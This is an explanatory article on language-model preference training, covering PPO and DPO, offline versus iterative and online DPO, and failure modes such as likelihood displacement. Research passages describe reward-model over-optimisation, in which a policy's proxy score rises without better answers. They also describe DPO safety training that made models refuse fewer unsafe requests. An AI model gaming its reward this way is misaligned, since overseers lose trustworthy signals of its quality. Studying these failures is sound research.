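# Iterative, online and hybrid preference optimisation: why language-model training moved away from offline DPO

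## Preference training from PPO to DPO, 2017 to 2023

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses a dataset of these pairs that stays fixed throughout training. Within about a year, many developers still used DPO but had replaced the fixed dataset with new answers sampled from the model during training.

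A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Predicting text well is a different skill from following instructions, so developers train the model further, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the models whose training recipe most later assistants started from (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

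Writing example answers is slow, and people often find it easier to judge two answers than to produce a good one. While preparing the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers found another reason to have annotators compare answers instead of writing them. They checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written.

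The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy.

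### From comparisons to an objective

To turn such pairs into something a model can optimise, researchers assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two scores sets how often people prefer one answer to the other. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

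Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. DPO later relies on this property. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's true value plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. The noise has to account for both real disagreement between raters and carelessness. Both are common, and Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

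In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next token, and training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

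Developers then train the language model itself, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy and writes π, to score well on the reward model. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, normally the SFT model that training starts from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy for giving answers much more often than the reference model would. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the policy tends to drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, for which a high score may mean little, and its answers become less varied.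 Meta set β at 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 chat models and at 0.005 for the larger ones.

Both terms of the objective are averages over answers sampled from the current policy, so the answers being averaged change as the policy changes.

### One step of PPO

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it. Developers therefore optimise the objective by sampling answers, scoring them and making the better ones more likely. For years the standard algorithm for this was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games.

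In each step of PPO, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each finished answer. The training program also subtracts a small KL penalty from the reward at each token, computed from the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for that token. Another network, the value model or critic, predicts the eventual score from each point in the answer. The advantage is the result minus this prediction, so it is positive where the answer turned out better than the critic predicted. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

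PPO limits how far one batch can push the policy. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips that ratio to a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and earned a positive advantage, the objective improves as its probability rises to 0.12, and then stops improving. This makes it safe to take several gradient steps on one batch before throwing it away and sampling the next. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0. With the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average score was 0.82. Without a clip or a penalty, it was −0.39, because training went badly wrong on one task.

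PPO's clip keeps each update close to the policy just before it, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model throughout training.

All this needs four models in memory:

- the policy, which is being trained;
- the reference model, frozen;
- the reward model, also frozen;
- the value model, which trains alongside the policy.

The value model is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), but it can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and initialised the value model from the reward model, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable.

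Sampling also takes time. Meta's team reported that each PPO iteration on their 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, with 512 answers per batch. They ran 200 to 400 iterations, for a total of about 18 to 37 hours. Generation was at first about 20 times slower than it should have been, because the software that split the model across machines was suited to training rather than sampling, and the team had to work around this.

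*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's sampling but drops its value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, the right answer's advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong one's is about −0.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since each answer's advantage is calculated only by comparison with the others in its group. Dropping the value model is still a large saving because it is typically the same size as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)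 notes.

### How DPO removes the loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same objective as RLHF, using algebra to remove the need for sampling, a separate reward model and a critic.

**The best policy has a known form.** Fix a prompt x and suppose the reward r is known. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

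Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective for this prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_best, so the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A small β makes the reweighting steep. At β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

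The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which had made the formula impractical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than 10^510 possible answers of a hundred tokens.

**Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

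An answer's reward is now β times a log-ratio, policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The normaliser term, β log Z(x), is the same in both rewards, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer one answer to another can then be written in terms of how likely each answer is under the policy and under the reference model, both of which are easy to compute.

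**Fit the policy to the pairs.** Put the policy in training in the place of π_best and maximise the likelihood of the recorded preferences. For a pair with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the earlier reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions, because every reward function has an equivalent of this form that implies the same preferences and the same best policy.

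For example, suppose β = 0.1 and, at some point in training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69.

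The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. This weight is 0.38 in the example, down from 0.50 at the start of training, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, although the chosen answer would then be *less* likely than when training began. The next section discusses the consequences.

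DPO runs much like supervised fine-tuning. It needs two models in memory, the policy and the reference, and generates no text during training.

The algebra shows that PPO and DPO have the same target, but they may not both reach it from the same data. The RLHF objective averages over answers sampled from the policy, whereas the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset. This difference would not matter if the pairs determined the reward of every answer the policy might give. No real dataset does that, so the source of the pairs matters.

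### Who writes the answers, and when

DPO's loss can be applied to any pairs. What separates the variants is which model generated the answers, and how recently.

| Scheme | Who generates the answers | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | Any model, or people | Once, before training begins |
| Iterative DPO | The latest version of the model | Before each of a few large rounds |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the model, refreshed every few training steps | Throughout training |
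| Online DPO | The current model | For every batch |

Answers are on-policy data if they come from the model in training or a very recent copy of it, and off-policy otherwise. The rows of the table form a scale, and refreshing the generating model more often moves a method from the first row towards the last. Moving down the table also brings back some of the work that DPO had removed, because the model has to generate text again and a person or an automated system has to label the new pairs.

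The literature does not use "online" and "iterative" consistently. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, separate online from offline DPO and classify iterative DPO as online. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves "iterative" for schemes that gather a very large batch of comparisons between policy updates, rather than updating after every pair. It says these schemes update so rarely because updating a language model is expensive. Anthropic's researchers used "online" in 2022 in another sense, described below.

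Discussions of "PPO versus DPO" often merge two choices that can vary independently, which loss to use and where the samples come from. The loss can be PPO's clipped policy gradient, DPO's pairwise loss, or plain imitation. Online DPO applies a pairwise loss to fresh samples. Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, applies an imitation loss to fresh samples by generating several answers, keeping the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuning on it as if a person had written it. Even PPO is slightly off-policy, since by its second gradient step on a batch the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers.

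A comparison of PPO with offline DPO therefore changes two things at once, and either could explain a win for PPO. *DeepSeekMath* explicitly separated them by placing rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO in a single framework and testing online against offline training as a separate factor.

### Early RLHF already ran in rounds

RLHF began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers applied it to language models, mostly for summarising text. InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in March 2022, using three steps: SFT, training a reward model on comparisons, and PPO. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

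Ouyang and colleagues already described the last two steps as a loop of collecting comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new policy. They used the loop sparingly, taking most of their comparisons from the supervised models and only some from models trained with PPO.

Anthropic ran the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where Bai, Jones and colleagues first examined how reward models break down. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising without a matching rise in the other. Bai and colleagues attributed this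 to a shortage of very good answers in the data, because a reward model trained mostly on mediocre answers has little basis for ranking excellent ones.

To remedy this, they had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current policy, mixed these comparisons with the old data, and retrained both the reward model and the policy, roughly every week. They called this "iterated online RLHF", but cautioned that each cycle trained a new model rather than continuing the old one. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the new data diverse.

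They also ran a controlled test, which matters because their deployed online models also had more data and better settings. One run used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split evenly between the original data, answers picked by rejection sampling, and answers from the online models. Everything else was the same, and the crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good early evidence that fresh comparisons help when used to train the reward model. It doesn't test whether the policy should learn from its own samples, because both policies were trained with PPO and did so throughout. The test also covered only helpfulness.

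Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2 and collected over 1.4 million comparisons in total. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward models had been trained on, and the team warned that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new distribution. So before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons on the latest model's answers. They trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, using only rejection sampling up to V4 and then applying PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model.

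The Llama 2 team described a difference between PPO and rejection sampling that anticipates the later debate about DPO. PPO draws each sample from the policy as updated by the previous step, while rejection sampling draws all the samples for a round from the model as it stood when the round began. The team observed that repeating the rounds makes this difference less pronounced.

Through V3, each version trained only on samples from the version before it, which weakened some abilities. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Training was also not fully on-policy, because only the 70-billion-parameter model went through rejection sampling itself, and the smaller models learned from its answers.

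### The turn to a fixed dataset

By 2023, the leading published recipes used new comparisons to train the reward model every week or so, and new samples from the policy at every PPO step or every round. Offline DPO replaced both with a single fixed set of preference pairs.

DPO was attractive because a team could run it with a public preference dataset and enough hardware for fine-tuning, whereas PPO required four models, a fast text generator and a good deal of tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes RLHF as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings, and repeated rounds of human labelling as effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

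Rafailov and colleagues' results also suggested that DPO performed no worse than PPO. Their main comparison was on summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people. At a sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) of 0, where PPO did best, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's fell much less. When human judges compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO's 26%.

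In a smaller experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well each method optimised its objective by training models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot the reward each method reached against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. Since the two methods share an objective, this suggests that PPO optimised it poorly in that set-up.

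The DPO team had no meaningful PPO baseline for dialogue, because the public PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned base model. They instead compared DPO with sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method.

These results supported DPO as a substitute for PPO that needs less compute, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They were a weak test of training on a fixed dataset, because the data stayed close to what the models themselves would produce. The summarisation pairs came from a different SFT model trained in much the same way as the one DPO started from. For dialogue, where the pairs came from an unknown model, the team first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference model. Their outline of the method also begins by sampling both answers from the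 reference model, and gives public datasets as the practical alternative. They also left open whether a DPO-trained policy could usefully label new data for itself.

The practical alternative spread. In October 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, which was trained with DPO on a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The release showed that a small team could turn an open 7-billion-parameter model into a strong chat assistant without any reinforcement learning. A mix of other chat models had written all the answers, so Zephyr's pairs were further from the policy than anything in Rafailov and colleagues' outline. In December Mistral AI released the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, trained with SFT and then DPO on paired feedback. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, DPO had a settled place in open training recipes by 2024, directly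 after SFT.

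## What goes wrong when DPO learns from a fixed dataset

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on how much the policy has changed the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training can raise or lower the probabilities of other possible answers to the same prompt without changing the loss. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't include sampling and scoring those answers, so the policy can become more likely to give bad ones while the loss keeps falling.

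### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the dataset compares two of them. With β = 1, training could turn the reference model in the first row into either of the policies below it.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Policy B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

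Both policies make the chosen answer about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. The reference model made them equally likely, so both policies have a margin of log 20, or about 3, and a loss of 0.05. A developer would hope for policy B, which nearly doubles the probability of the chosen answer. Policy A halves that probability and gives the unseen answer 79% of the time. Nobody compared the unseen answer with anything, so it could be excellent or terrible.

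The RLHF objective does distinguish between the two policies. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.91 for policy A and 0.40 for policy B, so A's penalty is more than twice as large, and A does better on the objective only if the reward model scores the unseen answer highly. PPO would also sample that answer often and get a score for it each time. Offline DPO doesn't distinguish between the policies, and it never samples the answer or gets a score for it.

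Policy A is also an easy way to lower the loss. The chosen answer can add at most log(1/0.4), or 0.92, to the margin, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The rejected answer's contribution has no limit, and in policy A it is 3.69. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows more generally that the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, and that if the probabilities of both recorded answers fall, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the data.

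The reference model in the loss does not prevent this, even though DPO was derived from an objective with a KL penalty over all answers. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the recorded answers. The best policies for that objective look like policy A. If some unrecorded answer has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, these policies give every recorded answer, including the chosen one, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

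This happens because each answer's share of the KL penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This expression is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. When the penalty covers only two answers, both can fall to 37% of their reference probabilities, which would be impossible for every answer under a penalty covering them all, because probabilities sum to one. The proof concerns theoretically optimal solutions and does not show that training reaches them.

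### Whether PPO could reach the same policies

According to a theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), every policy that PPO can reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset and then optimising against it also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. However, PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half of the proof reuses the DPO algebra. If a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, its optimal policy has a DPO loss equal to the reward model's loss, and no policy can have a lower DPO loss. So if PPO can exploit a mistake in the reward model, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss.

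Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers to show that DPO can favour an answer that PPO would rule out. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 0. The dataset has one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b = 0, so a policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time minimises the loss. PPO's best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, so the probability of y₃ stays at 0 whatever its reward.

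The counterexample requires y₃ to have a reference probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no answer meets that condition. If y₃ has even a tiny reference probability, a reward model that scores it high enough would make nearly the same bad policy optimal for PPO too, and the single comparison doesn't rule out that reward model. So the theorem's claim that PPO's solutions are a strict subset of DPO's doesn't apply to real language models.

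In practice, DPO and PPO differ in how they treat unseen answers during training. In a small synthetic test, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible answers each, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO sampled them and applied the KL penalty, which kept their probabilities low.

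### A test of distribution shift

Xu and colleagues then looked at distribution shift, the mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model produces. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The chosen answer in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its answers differed from those in the pairs. They scored the results with separate evaluation models and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, an existing model trained for this task.

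| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
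| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Adding an extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers before running DPO on the same pairs raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this gain to a smaller distribution shift. That is plausible, but the extra SFT also taught the model safe answers directly, which would help even if the shift did no harm.

In the iterative DPO runs, a learned reward model labelled each round's new answers, and the latest model became the new reference. By the third round, the safety rate had reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO's. Because the labels and reference model changed along with the samples, fresh samples may not account for all of the improvement. Helpfulness stayed near −3 in every round, far below PPO's +1.69, which PPO reached from the Alpaca model without the extra SFT. PPO also beat iterative DPO in most comparisons on dialogue and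 coding tests, which a later section covers.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the loss can fall even as the chosen answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

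The loss permits displacement, but that doesn't explain why training would cause it. If a model stored a separate score for every answer, a DPO step on one pair would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen answer could only become more likely.

A language model uses the same parameters to score every answer. It turns the text so far into a long vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary.

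Training a model to prefer No to Never can make Yes more likely. Suppose each token's vector had one coordinate, for strength of denial, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. The training changes the hidden state by No's coordinate minus Never's, which is 1 − 2 = −1. Each token's score changes by −1 times its coordinate, so Yes gains 1, No loses 1 and Never loses 2. This raises No relative to Never, as the loss requires, but it raises Yes relative to both.

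Razin and colleagues proved the general version of this for a simplified model in which training adjusts the hidden states and token vectors directly. They also observed it in real models, training each with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of Yes were among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes".

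For longer answers, the theory predicts more displacement when the hidden states along the two answers are similar. Razin and colleagues measure this with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S_chosen, S_rejected⟩ − ‖S_chosen‖²

Here S is the sum of the hidden states along an answer, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

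Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland give another account of where the lost probability goes. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), they found that pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely. This matters most when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a possible cause.

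In Razin and colleagues' most worrying result, DPO training meant to make models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. They had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, refusals counted as preferred, and another model broke ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. As in the No and Never example, training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability towards compliance.

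Each model had written its own pairs just before training, so the pairs were on-policy at the start. Sampling from the model beforehand therefore does not prevent displacement. It may even have contributed to the displacement here, since a model that usually refuses will often produce two similar refusals. Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models and found no displacement. They do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following.

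### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Bai and colleagues ran into over-optimisation, where a policy's score on its reward model keeps rising without a matching improvement in its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training the policy against a second, which had been trained on the first one's labels. DPO might seem immune because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

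In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. IPO was the least prone to this decline and showed little or none at the largest size.

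The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from the data, so models could show much the same pattern of over-optimisation with or without an explicit reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace this to the data placing too few constraints on the policy. Suppose two raters disagree, so the dataset contains both "y₁ beats y₂" and "y₂ beats y₁", and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also makes them equally likely. A policy could do this by giving each answer 50%, or by giving each 1% and a third, unseen answer 98%. They prove that, under conditions like these, the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to unseen answers. Unlike Xu and colleagues' counterexample, this one doesn't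 require the reference model to give any answer zero probability.

Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of recorded pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. To find out when to stop training, a developer would therefore have to sample and judge the model's answers, a step DPO was meant to avoid.

Rafailov and colleagues also caution against treating every fall in the chosen answers' probability as a fault. In their experiments, win rates first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and got worse only later. Some decline is expected because developers often start by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The log-ratio of policy to reference, averaged over the reference model's own samples, is minus a KL divergence, so it turns negative as soon as the policy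 changes.

Pipano and colleagues saw the later decline in a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO on the same kind of summaries. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons with the original model after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that became less likely during the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three.

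### Repairs that keep the dataset fixed

A simple repair is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss with some weight. In the example at the start of this section, that term is 1.61 for policy A and 0.27 for policy B, so the combined loss favours B. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives another reason why this helps. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, DPO's gradient on the chosen answer vanishes, but the SFT term still raises the chosen answer's probability.

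Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the term on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on one set of pairs, each with a correct, chosen solution and an incorrect one. Plain DPO reached 61.8% accuracy, and DPO with the term reached 73.1%. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the term added. Starting plain DPO from a model fine-tuned on the chosen solutions gave only 60.3%, so the term has to be applied during DPO.

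The right weight seems to depend on the task. Pang and colleagues chose 1, whereas *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 on a chat benchmark and found 0.03 worked best. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the term largely stopped the chosen answers from losing probability, but the models still got worse at tasks outside the training data.

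DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is proportional to

max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x)))

This rules out policy A but doesn't solve the underlying problem. A policy that gives the chosen answer 0.40, the rejected one 0.02 and the unseen one 0.58 incurs no penalty and has the same DPO loss of 0.05, although the unseen answer's probability has nearly tripled. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead scales down the rejected answer's part of the margin to reduce how much similar answers affect each other's probabilities.

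Developers can also filter the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an added SFT term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more, so the method discarded most of the data. Filtering can also make a model less helpful. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs of two safe answers, their model's safety rate rose to 95.8% but its helpfulness fell from +2.46 to −2.86, because those pairs had taught it which safe answers were more useful.

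Pipano and colleagues instead changed the penalty, replacing KL divergence with a measure that is lowest when an answer keeps the probability the reference model gave it. Their loss, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for any answer that becomes less likely. Chosen answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO. The trained model won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of comparisons with the original model after one, two and four passes through the data, so it did not deteriorate with more training but did not improve much either.

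A controlled comparison suggests that such changes to the loss often make little difference. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with DPO and 19 variants, including DPO-Positive, five times each. After correcting for the number of tests, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO. With five runs per method, the study could have missed modest gains, and the best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. In the same study, a version of GRPO, which samples from the current model, beat DPO by 8.9 points, though it also uses a different loss. Pang and colleagues' 11-point gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss barely matters, but their model was nearly 50 times larger, and Li found that the ranking of methods changed with model size.

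Some limits come from the form of the loss. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) considered a reference model that answers some prompts ideally and others badly. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a policy trained with DPO or a similar loss improves on the prompts the reference model answers badly, it must get worse on those the reference model answers ideally. While the policy matches the reference model, the loss's margin between two responses is zero whichever one people prefer, and training can almost always lower the loss by moving the policy away from the reference model. Their proof assumes response pairs sampled from the reference model, so better-matched data would not remove this problem.

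Other limits come from the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, showed that the loss gives no direct signal to make a good answer more likely if the dataset does not contain it. Its probability may still change because answers share parameters, but not because it is good. They also derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

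π_DPO(y|x) ∝ (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the trained model matches π_w, the distribution of the chosen answers, so it does no better on average than the answers it learned from. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

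## How iterative and online DPO work

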